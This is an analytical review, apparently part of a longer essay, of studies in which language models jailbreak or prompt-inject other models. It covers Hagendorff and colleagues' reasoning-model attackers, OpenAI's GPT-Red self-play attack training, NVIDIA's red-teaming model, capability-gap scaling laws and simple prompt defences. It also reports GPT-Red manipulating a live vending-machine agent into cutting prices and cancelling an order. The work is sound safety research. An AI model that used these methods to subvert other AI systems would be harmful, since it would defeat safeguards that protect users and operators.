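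Moore and colleagues found that the same conversation can succeed with one target and fail with another. They took o3's games against people with assigned values and hidden information, and calculated what the program would have chosen after receiving the same facts. o3 had persuaded 51% of the people, but the program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games. This shows that a high success rate with people can depend on their willingness to cooperate. It doesn't show how well o3 would have done against a language model, because the program is not one.

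Claude's influence on quiz takers weakened as they gained experience with it, but a target model without memory between conversations cannot learn from a previous attempt, so an attacker can try again as often as its access allows. However, refusal training may let a model resist an argument that would convince most people. Models can also be swayed by text that would probably persuade nobody, such as the random tokens in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. How well an attacker persuades people may therefore not predict how well it persuades models.

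## Reasoning models instructed to attack other language models

The most direct evidence about persuading models comes from experiments in which one model attacks another. In the best-known experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues had four reasoning models try to jailbreak nine widely used models, and three of the four often succeeded. This is stronger evidence that reasoning models can jailbreak other models than that reasoning training made them good at it. The headline success rate of 97.14% is also easy to misread.

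### How the experiment worked

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B. Some targets were also reasoning models.

The researchers used Grok 3 to write 70 harmful goals in seven areas, including cybercrime, weapons and self-harm, and checked them by hand. Each attacker received a goal in its instructions, along with guidance on how to run the conversation, and worked without further help. The target received only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, and could see the whole conversation but not the attacker's private reasoning.

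Testing each of four attackers against each of nine targets on 70 goals produced 2,520 conversations of ten turns each, for a total of 25,200 target outputs. Longer conversations did not raise the success rate in the researchers' tests.

Three language models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored each output for harm from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers averaged the scores and counted an output as a jailbreak only if the average was 5, which required a 5 from all three judges. They could check the accuracy of only some answers, so a top score does not mean that the instructions would have worked.

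The judges agreed well on which outputs were more harmful, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.883 (1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on exact scores, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.516 (0 is the agreement expected by chance). The lower agreement matters because the success rate depends on one exact score. The researchers also scored 100 outputs themselves, and their averages closely matched the judges'.

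Even a fairly accurate judge can distort comparisons between targets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks on two targets truly succeed half the time and the judge classifies about 80% of each target's outputs correctly. If the judge misses more successes with one target and raises more false alarms with the other, the measured success rates can be 46% and 60%. In the study under discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were both judges and targets, so they scored their own outputs. The human check covered 100 outputs, or about 11 per target, which is too few to rule out such differences in judge error.

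### What the 97.14% figure means

Of the 70 goals, 68 (97.14%) reached the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. A goal counted as a success even if the other 35 pairings failed, so 97.14% is not the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak.

Pooling results in this way can turn a low success rate into a high one, just as repeated attempts on a single target can. Suppose each pairing has an independent 5% chance of achieving a goal. The chance that at least one of *n* pairings succeeds is 1 − 0.95^*n*:

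| Pairings pooled | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 (one target, all attackers) | 18.5% |
| 9 (one attacker, all targets) | 37.0% |
| 36 (all attackers and targets) | 84.2% |

The formula cannot give the average success rate of the real pairings, because they were neither independent nor equally hard. The published totals limit that rate to between about 10% and 47%. Counting each achieved goal once for each target gives at least 255 successes in the 2,520 conversations, which sets the lower limit. The upper limit assumes that every attacker succeeded wherever the totals allow.

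The share of outputs that received the top score is lower still, ranging across the seven areas from 2.31% for drug-related goals to 7.89% for cybercrime goals.

Press reports can blur this distinction. Financial Express described the result as a 97.14% success rate "across the tested combinations", although it warned against treating the number as a universal rate. The pooled figure shows whether someone with access to all these models could get a harmful answer from at least one of them, but it is of little use to the developer of a particular model.

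### Results by attacker and by target

The attackers' results differed widely. In the table, a goal counts if the attacker achieved it against at least one target. Each attacker received 6,300 replies.

| Attacker | Goals achieved (of 70) | Share of goals | Average harm score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 90% | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 | 87.14% | 2.192 | 1,014 |
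| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% | 1.704 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

These rates are also pooled across the nine targets, so DeepSeek-R1 would achieve 90% of the goals if it had an independent 23% chance against each target. In their August 2025 preprint, Hagendorff and colleagues gave 95% confidence intervals of 81–95% for DeepSeek-R1 and 77–93% for Grok 3 Mini, so chance could explain the difference. Grok 3 Mini had the higher average harm score partly because it kept asking for more after a success, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often stopped.

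The article's main text gives rates for seven of the targets, counting a goal if at least one of the four attackers achieved it.

| Target | Goals achieved against it (of 70) | Share of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90% |

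An attack's success depended as much on the target model as on the attacker. Claude 4 Sonnet refused in about half of its replies, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek-V3. All four attackers together achieved only two goals against Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Did reasoning make the difference?

The researchers also sent each goal directly to the targets, without an attacker. Grok 3 had the highest average harm score, at only 0.557. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring answers, but these covered only three of the 70 goals. Conversations with an attacker clearly made the targets more likely to give harmful answers. Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average harm score on the direct requests, so a model's response to a direct request may be a poor guide to how well it resists a longer attack.

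However, a direct request gave each target one chance to fail, while the conversations gave it 40 chances per goal (ten turns with each of four attackers). Chouldechova and colleagues found that repetition alone can be effective. They sent 160 unmodified requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and sampled 50 answers to each. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier evaluation had reported 88% for the best jailbreak it tried on that model, although it used a different judge. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn attack may outperform another simply because it has a larger search budget.

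A useful control would have been a fixed script that repeated the request for ten turns without planning. Repetition alone may sometimes be enough to jailbreak a model. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), which tests jailbreaks of medical assistants, three conversations went from the safest score to the worst in a single turn after the attacker merely restated its request.

To test the role of reasoning, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. They chose it because it rarely refuses to act as an attacker. On a random subset of the goals, 4 of 900 target outputs received the top harm score, and the average was 0.885. The researchers concluded that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

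The figures behind that conclusion measure different things. DeepSeek-V3's 0.4% is a share of outputs, while the 97.14% is a share of goals. The 900 outputs are consistent with ten goals, nine targets and ten turns, the same size as the researchers' test of a defence. If so, DeepSeek-V3 achieved between one and four of the ten goals, or 10–40%, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1, pooled over the same nine targets. Even 40% would be well below 90%, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 97% and 0.4%.

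DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a fairly good pair to compare because DeepSeek built them from the same pre-trained model. However, DeepSeek-R1 also had fine-tuning other than reasoning training, which could account for some of the difference between them. The researchers refined the attack instructions through extensive pretesting, and if they pretested with reasoning models, the instructions may have suited DeepSeek-V3 less well. DeepSeek-V3 was also the only non-reasoning attacker, so its results may not hold for other non-reasoning models.

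Qwen3 235B's failure shows that reasoning alone does not make a model an effective attacker. It achieved only nine goals, and its average harm score of 0.55 was below DeepSeek-V3's. It often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak. Training on mathematics gives a model little practice at concealing a plan or staying in an adversarial role.

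Some of the planning also came from the researchers' instructions. When the researchers gave the attackers only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers did not appear able to succeed. The full instructions suggested strategies, and the attackers mostly used those rather than inventing their own. The results are therefore better evidence that reasoning models can carry out a suggested approach over several turns than that they can devise one.

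*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) made a more controlled comparison. It used Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run with or without written reasoning, to write attacks on AI agents that use tools such as email. The table shows the share of test cases in which the agent did something harmful.

| Model running the target agent | Attacker without reasoning | Attacker with reasoning | Difference (percentage points) |
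|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 25.5% | +7.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.7% | 25.9% | +5.2 |
| o4-mini | 23.3% | 36.8% | +13.5 |

Reasoning helped against all three targets, but the attacker also had some success without it, so reasoning is probably not essential for attacks in general. Qwen3-8B had already been trained to reason in both conditions, so the comparison, like the chess experiments, measures only the effect of reasoning during the task. Zhao and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in models arguing for wrong answers and found no consistent benefit unless the target also saw the reasoning. The benefit may therefore depend on what the attacker has to do.

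### Tests with newer models

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) is the closest counterpart with 2026 models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked itself and the other two on 21 tasks. The target might have to protect a password or evaluate a supplier. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and remembered the earlier ones, while the target started afresh each time. A program checked each output for a specific violation, such as a disclosed secret.

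The attackers succeeded in 108 of 945 contests, or 11.43%. The rate for individual pairings ranged from 2.9% to 22.9%. These rates are far below the 97.14% that Hagendorff and colleagues reported, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted successes. At least one attack succeeded on 15 of the 21 tasks, so pooling the results their way would give a success rate of 71%.

The experiment also provides better evidence that attackers learn from their targets' responses. Almost no attack succeeded on the first attempt, but within 15 attempts the success rate reached 7.9% against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On three tasks, Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts or the target's replies. It failed in all 36 contests, while an attacker that could see them won 13. Both attackers had the same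 number of attempts, so persistence alone does not explain the wins.

Memory also helped the targets. In another test on three tasks, letting the target remember the conversation reduced the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. The targets in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment had this kind of memory, which is another reason not to compare the two experiments' success rates directly. Jain and colleagues did not include a non-reasoning attacker, so their results cannot show what reasoning contributed.

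In a smaller test, by contrast, most of the successful attacks did not require planning over several turns. *ADVERSA* (2026), whose targets included GPT-5.2, reported that 4 of 15 conversations crossed the threshold for a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. With so few conversations, the overall rate is very uncertain.

Some newer models score poorly as attackers because they refuse to take part. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, had almost no success against GPT-4.1 before the researchers trained it to attack, and attributes this to strong refusal training. *MultiTurnPSB* reports that a Claude attacker's refusal rate rose from 7.9% to 53.9% over three turns, which made the target look safer than it was.

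### A simple defence

Hagendorff and colleagues tested a defence that requires no retraining. They added the same instruction to every message a target received, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for something harmful or escalated towards it. DeepSeek-R1 then attacked all nine targets with ten randomly chosen goals, sending 900 messages in total.

Only five of the 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer. DeepSeek-R1's average harm score fell from 1.844 in the main experiment to 0.855, and its mean maximum score from 4.019 to 2.552. The defence seems to have prevented most of the detailed answers, but the targets still produced some milder harmful content. As with the DeepSeek-V3 control, the five top-scoring answers could cover up to five of the ten goals.

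The researchers did not measure how often the added instruction made the targets refuse legitimate requests. Such refusals could be a significant problem, because a conversation with a nurse or a security engineer can contain messages that look like an escalation. The attackers also could not adapt to the defence over repeated conversations, as a determined person could.

Jain and colleagues' results suggest that telling target models to trust the original task over later text that contradicts it may protect them against only some attacks. Across six tasks, adding a paragraph with this instruction reduced the attacker's success rate from 40.7% to 25.9%. On a task that attackers had exploited by claiming false authority, successes fell from 13 of 45 to none. But on a task that involved protecting a secret, attackers succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

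Hagendorff and colleagues also suggest using separate models to screen a target's outputs for harm, as the judge models did in their study. They expect this to be slow and expensive if several large models have to read every answer.

### The "alignment regression" thesis

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that their results point to an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models may weaken the safety of earlier ones. As models get better at reasoning, they get better at finding ways around other models' safeguards. A model that was safe enough at release could then become easier to exploit, even though it had not changed. The preprint applied this argument mainly to older models without reasoning, and the published article extends it to earlier, less capable models in general.

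The experiment supports part of this argument by showing that reasoning models available in 2025 could jailbreak many models then in wide use without fine-tuning or complicated software. Anyone able to write suitable instructions could automate work that had required skilled people, which makes attacks cheaper.

The experiment cannot show a trend, because the researchers tested four attackers from only one period. To detect a regression, they would have to test successive generations of attackers against the same targets, with the same instructions and number of attempts. Grok 3 Mini achieved almost seven times as many goals as Qwen3 235B, but nothing in the experiment links this difference to reasoning ability.

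Newer target models were not consistently more resistant to attack. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024 without reasoning training, resisted more of the goals than Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, but Claude 4 Sonnet, also released in 2025, resisted almost all of them. Developers' safety training probably explains more of these differences than the models' age does.

Later evidence suggests that more capable attackers succeed more often against fixed targets. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that seven targets resisted an average of 42.1% of prompt injection scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash and 23.1% when it was Gemini 4 Argon. All the attackers used reasoning, so something other than reasoning may have made the stronger one more effective.

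For safety to regress across the whole field, new targets would also have to improve too slowly to offset better attackers. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models as targets and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. This counts against the idea that progress in reasoning generally makes models less safe, although the developers of those three may also have put more effort into safety.

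Turning on reasoning can make a target model more or less vulnerable to attack. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares four models on 224 harmful prompts in Korean. With reasoning on, the share of successful attacks rose by 21.8 percentage points for A.X K2 and 5.8 points for its predecessor, barely changed for Qwen3.5, and fell by 25.5 points for GLM-5.1. The report attributes the variation to how each model's safety behaviour is divided between its written reasoning and its final answer. Because the prompts were fixed, the results do not measure how well the models resist an attacker that adapts to their replies.

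## What general ability supplies and what attack training adds

The attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment were general-purpose models following written instructions. A developer can also train a model specifically to attack. Comparing that model with the one it started from shows how much attack skill came from general training and how much the attack training added. Anyone who can use a general model can use the skill it already has, unless refusals or filters stop them, while the added skill is available only to people who can run the attack training or get hold of the trained model.

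The calculation resembles the one for transfer:

taught skill = success rate after attack training − success rate before it

As with transfer, the two tests have to use the same conditions, including, in this case, the same targets. The rate before attack training measures the skill the model already has. That skill comes from all of the model's earlier training, so the rate doesn't show how much reasoning training contributed.

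The largest such specialist model is GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. OpenAI built it for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. GPT-Red mainly produces prompt injections, and OpenAI keeps it separate from the models it releases.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a form of self-play in which an attacker and a group of defender models learn at the same time. Both sides start as reasoning models, so the attack training comes on top of reasoning training. Each round has six steps:

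1. The training software picks an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert content, such as an email or a web page, and gives the attacker a harmful goal.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. It then submits a final version.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack obeys the rules of the scenario. An invalid attack earns no reward.
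5. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to the result.

The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and also finishing the original task. In most scenarios, the rewards therefore don't simply mirror each other:

| What the defender does | Attacker rewarded | Defender rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the attacker's goal | yes | no |
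| Ignores the attack and finishes the task | no | yes |
| Ignores the attack but abandons the task | no | no |

Without the last rule, a defender could learn to stop working whenever it saw anything unusual, which would make it hard to attack but useless as an assistant.

The validity checks prevent a similar problem on the attacker's side. An attacker could easily win by changing something no real outsider controls, such as the search tool itself, so GPT-Red is allowed to edit only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject requests that already contain the harmful information, because a successful answer would add nothing new.

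GPT-Red still has some advantages over a typical outsider. It can test drafts on the defender, and it sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, often with the defender's token probabilities. Its success rates may therefore be higher than an equally skilled outsider could achieve.

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it against GPT-5.5 and earlier models. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI mixed in some ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would remain good at following instructions and writing code.

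### GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red in the same harness

GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, so comparing the two is an unusually good way to see what attack training adds. Wallace and colleagues compared them on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. The researchers replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by the models, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. The percentages below come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

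| Attacker | Could test drafts on the target | Success against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | competition entries | 13% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.5, one attack | no | about the same as the humans |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | clearly better than without testing |
| GPT-Red | yes | 84% of scenarios |

Wallace and colleagues chart and describe GPT-5.5's results but give no percentages in the text. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single untested attack, so testing drafts on the target and attack training must together account for most of GPT-Red's 71-point lead.

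Attack training had an effect beyond that of general ability. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both had made the same number of test queries and so received the same amount of feedback. It also tended to make more queries, which gave it a further advantage.

The 84% and 13% figures are a poor measure of how GPT-Red compares with people in general. The human attacks came from an existing data set, while GPT-Red could revise each attack against OpenAI's own copy of the challenge. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red would not consider.

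Another experiment shows that a model with no attack training can benefit from a target's responses. The researchers gave a helpful-only model a fixed number of queries. In one condition it made separate attempts, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. It succeeded on more tasks when it could see the results, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Jain and colleagues found the same benefit with commercial models. Some skill at adapting to a target therefore comes from general training, although the model needs a suitable harness to use it.

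General ability alone seems not to be enough against harder targets. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red attack a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. Each of the ten tasks was to make the agent leak data, and none had appeared in GPT-Red's training. The attackers could choose which task to try next and apply lessons from one task to another. Across three runs each, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easier tasks and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

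Ten tasks are too few to show exactly where the difference begins. But a test with only easy targets could miss most of what attack training adds, and a test with only hard ones could make a general model look harmless.

GPT-Red also attacked a live system, an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Skill learned in training scenarios can work on a real product that GPT-Red had only partial information about. The researchers do not report whether GPT-5.5 tried the same attack, so this test does not show how much the attack training added.

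### How free was GPT-5.5's skill?

OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 to use tools and resist attacks, so its skill did not come only from learning to solve mathematics and programming problems. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI had been using attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 had therefore practised recognising prompt injections, which may have made it better at writing them. If so, some of the skill that seems to come from general ability was a side effect of safety training.

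Refusal training could distort the comparison in the other direction. GPT-5.5 had learned to decline harmful requests, while GPT-Red had earned rewards for attacking, so if GPT-5.5 sometimes held back, part of the measured gap reflects willingness rather than ability. Running a helpful-only version of GPT-5.5 in the same harness would show how large that part is.

The choice of target also matters. GPT-5.1 was older than GPT-5.5, and an attacker's success may depend heavily on how far its general ability exceeds the target's, which the next section examines. GPT-5.5 might have needed more attack training to do as well against a model of its own generation.

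These results make it likely that general training now supplies useful attack skill, but they don't show that reasoning training is the part responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to test a version of GPT-5.5 from before its reasoning training, with the same tools and number of queries.

### Practice against changing targets

An attacker can improve by learning how to investigate a target, or by finding one weakness and exploiting it repeatedly. Only the first skill helps much against an unfamiliar target. Wallace and colleagues found that the choice of training partners affects which skill an attacker learns.

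When the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it became good at beating that defender but did worse against others. It was also more likely to settle on a few styles of attack. They report this without figures, but the result fits what Liu and colleagues found when they trained a model on games against a fixed opponent.

In self-play, the defender learns to resist the current attacks, so the attacker has to find others. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender adapted and rose again as the attacker found something new. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just learning to beat the latest defender while forgetting how to beat old ones.

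Self-play with only one defender often still led to a narrow range of attacks, so the researchers added more defenders. In one experiment, they trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight. Some failed, so the attacker had apparently learned to probe each defender and adjust its approach.

That skill is close to forming the picture of the target described in premise 3. General models have often been poor at this, as o3 was when it had to question the program in Moore and colleagues' persuasion game. Attack training against varied defenders may teach models to gather information about the target. Mathematics problems rarely require this because they include everything the solver needs.

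General ability and attack training can also be compared by how well each kind of attacker trains defenders. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: an untrained model, an untrained model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The defenders that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests outside their training. An untrained attacker is therefore less useful for training defenders, even when it can test its drafts.

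GPT-Red's attacks also worked on some models outside its training. When the researchers replayed a set of them on other GPT versions, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. But these targets came from the same company and probably shared much of their training data and methods, so the result is weaker evidence of general skill than success against models from several developers would be.

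### Training a small model for unfamiliar goals

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether attack training carries over to goals that a model has not practised. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 36,220 prompts, each asking for an attack with a stated goal. They trained separate attackers against Qwen3-8B itself, Gemma-3-12B and Mixtral-8x22B, then tested them against Qwen3-8B and Gemma.

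A successful attack earned a reward of 1, an unsuccessful one 0, and badly formatted output −0.2 in the best-performing version. A larger model wrote a marking guide for each goal, and another language model used the guide to decide whether the attack had worked. The researchers chose this over a purpose-built checker because they wanted a method that would work for new goals.

The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

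| Attacker | Practised goals | Unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before attack training | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Trained version with the best validation score | 85% | 29.35% |
| Best version trained against Qwen3-8B | not stated | 37.8% |

The 37.8% figure is the most favourable one. The researchers used results on the practised goals, not the unseen ones, to choose the version that scored 29.35%. A developer preparing for unknown goals would have to choose the same way, so 29.35% is the fairer estimate of the method's performance.

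On that estimate, attack training added about 51 percentage points on practised goals and 8.5 points on unseen ones. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because a language model judged success on the practised goals and fixed programs checked it on the unseen ones. Some unseen goals also scored zero before and after training, because the model that wrote the prompts had changed the goal so much that the attacks no longer matched the check. These zeros lower the unseen-goal averages before and after training and probably hide some of the improvement. Even so, the attacker seems to have learned much more about its practised goals than about attacking in general.

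Success on practised goals kept improving over three passes through the training data, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the model began to fit the training goals too closely after the first pass. Attackers trained against a different model also transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen3-8B on practised goals, but not on unseen ones.

Some of the score gain from attack training may come from better formatting or fewer refusals rather than greater skill at attacking, because the reward penalised bad formatting and the starting model had been through safety training. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, refusals were the main obstacle for the attacker that had not been trained to attack, so a model's score before attack training can understate the attacking skill it already has from general ability.

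The NVIDIA results also show how accessible attack training is. GPT-Red needed a computing budget that few organisations have, but Padmakumar and colleagues improved a small, publicly available model with a standard training method. Their targets were much weaker than current frontier models, so the result is weak evidence of how well such an attacker would do against frontier models.

### What the targets gained

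Attack training can also help defenders. OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. If targets improve as fast as attackers do, premise 4 of the argument for transfer fails.

The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back entire data sets and one type of work, coding with extensive tool use. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks. Some held-out attacks still worked often, but the model had learned more than the examples it had seen.

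In the copy of the public competition, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. This is not directly comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1 because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the newer rate is the number of successful attacks divided by all queries to the target, whereas the 84% is a share of scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rate for Sol as 3.77%, or roughly one query in 27, so a persistent attacker could still expect some successes. The rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve, because the tests left out the filters OpenAI places around its products.

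Other tests showed improvement. According to TechRepublic, Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. On one class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. On a fixed set of known attacks delivered through search results and other tools, GPT-5.1 scored 42.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 69.7% and Sol scored 91.0%, according to the system card. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

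None of the human attacks from the competition worked on GPT-5.6; the one apparent success was a grading error. The attacks were fixed, so this was a weaker test than one in which their writers could adapt them to the new model.

All of these results come from OpenAI, which chose the attacker, the targets and most of the tests. Results from an outside prompt injection benchmark, which The Decoder identifies as Gray Swan's, are less favourable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, almost the same as the 20.8% against GPT-5.5.

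The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. On the Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to OpenAI's 3.77%. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured 20.0% is lower, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others and repeated attempts add little on the hard ones. GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so both models in the benchmark comparison had this kind of training.

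The three versions of GPT-5.6 ranked differently on the two tests:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, share of queries that succeeded | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

Luna was the hardest to attack in OpenAI's test and the easiest in Gray Swan's. This reversal may not mean much, because the differences in OpenAI's test are small and the two tests count success differently. But it could also be because some of GPT-5.6's resistance is specific to GPT-Red's style of attack. Anthropic published the Gray Swan results when it released Claude Opus 5, and had a commercial interest in the comparison. Opus 5's attack success rate was 2.0% within 15 attempts, so training against GPT-Red is evidently not the only way to make a model hard to attack.

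The improvement was also limited to the kinds of attack that GPT-Red had practised most. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several turns and attacks that use images. In OpenAI's tests with multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since added new safety training to GPT-6 Astra and tested it with newer red-teaming models. It reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than Sol, including in longer conversations.

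## When attacker and target both become more capable

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to make GPT-5.6 harder to attack. General progress also helps both attackers and targets, because new models can serve as either. Premise 4 of the argument for transfer requires that the target's progress does not cancel the attacker's. In the largest experiment on this question, an attack's success depended on the difference in ability between attacker and target, so older systems that stay in use are the most exposed.

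### Measuring the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak one another. The first version of the paper covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs, and the revised version more than 600. The attackers wrote in ordinary language, much as human testers do. The researchers first removed the attackers' refusals so that the results would measure ability rather than willingness.

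An attack counted as successful if at least one of up to 25 attempts at a goal worked, so the success rates are shares of goals, not of attempts.

The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects ranging from mathematics to psychology. The capability gap is the attacker's score minus the target's, after a transformation explained below. More capable models were better attackers, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

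The second pattern may not come from ability alone. Developers have put more work into safety training over time, so targets with high scores have often had more safety training too. Because the experiment compares existing models, it cannot separate these two causes.

### The curve and a worked example

Benchmark scores and success rates both lie between 0 and 1, so a straight line would eventually predict impossible values. The researchers avoid this by using the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

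logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly has odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, and a logit of about 1.386. At 62%, the odds are about 1.63 and the logit about 0.490. The curve is then:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap + 0.79

The paper gives the last number as −0.79, but the minus sign is probably a mistake. Most of the corresponding numbers in its appendix are positive, with a median of about +1.2 excluding four outliers. The text also describes an equally capable attacker as highly effective, which fits poorly with the 31% success rate that −0.79 implies.

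Suppose that attacker and target both score 0.62. The gap is zero, so the logit of the success rate is 0.79 and the success rate is about 69%. If a new target scores 0.80, the gap becomes about −0.897. The logit falls to 1.73 × (−0.897) + 0.79, or about −0.76, and the success rate falls to 32%. The same calculation gives the other predictions in this table.

| Attacker's score | Target at 0.62 | Target at 0.80 | Target at 0.90 |
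|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 69% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 91% | 69% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 98% | 90% | 69% |

When both models improve equally, the attack success rate stays at 69%. With the printed −0.79, it would stay at 31%, so the sign changes how often an equally capable attacker succeeds but not the effect of equal progress. On this curve, improvements in the target can cancel improvements in the attacker, but only if the deployed target is replaced with a better model. If a company builds a product on a model scoring 0.62 and never updates it, the product stays in the first column, where attack success rises from 69% to 98% as attackers improve. Hagendorff and colleagues' "alignment regression" is most plausible for such systems.

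The curve also implies that an attacker that doesn't improve will succeed less often as its targets become more capable. Panfilov and colleagues warn that human testers, whose abilities are roughly fixed, may become ineffective against future models. A developer that relied on them could then conclude that a new model is safer when the testers are just less able to find its flaws.

These rates are much lower per attempt. If all 25 attempts at a goal had the same independent chance of success, success on 69% of goals would correspond to success on about 4.5% of attempts, and 91% to about 9.3%. Real attempts are not independent, so this conversion is rough.

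Predictions for the most capable models need particular caution, because the logit magnifies small differences near the top of the scale. Against a target at 0.90, raising the attacker's score from 0.90 to 0.92 raises the predicted success rate from 69% to 77%. A few wrongly marked benchmark questions could produce that 0.02 difference in scores. Individual targets also depart from the curve. With the median constant of about +1.2, for example, the success rate for equal models would be 77% instead of 69%.

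### What the curve can predict about reasoning

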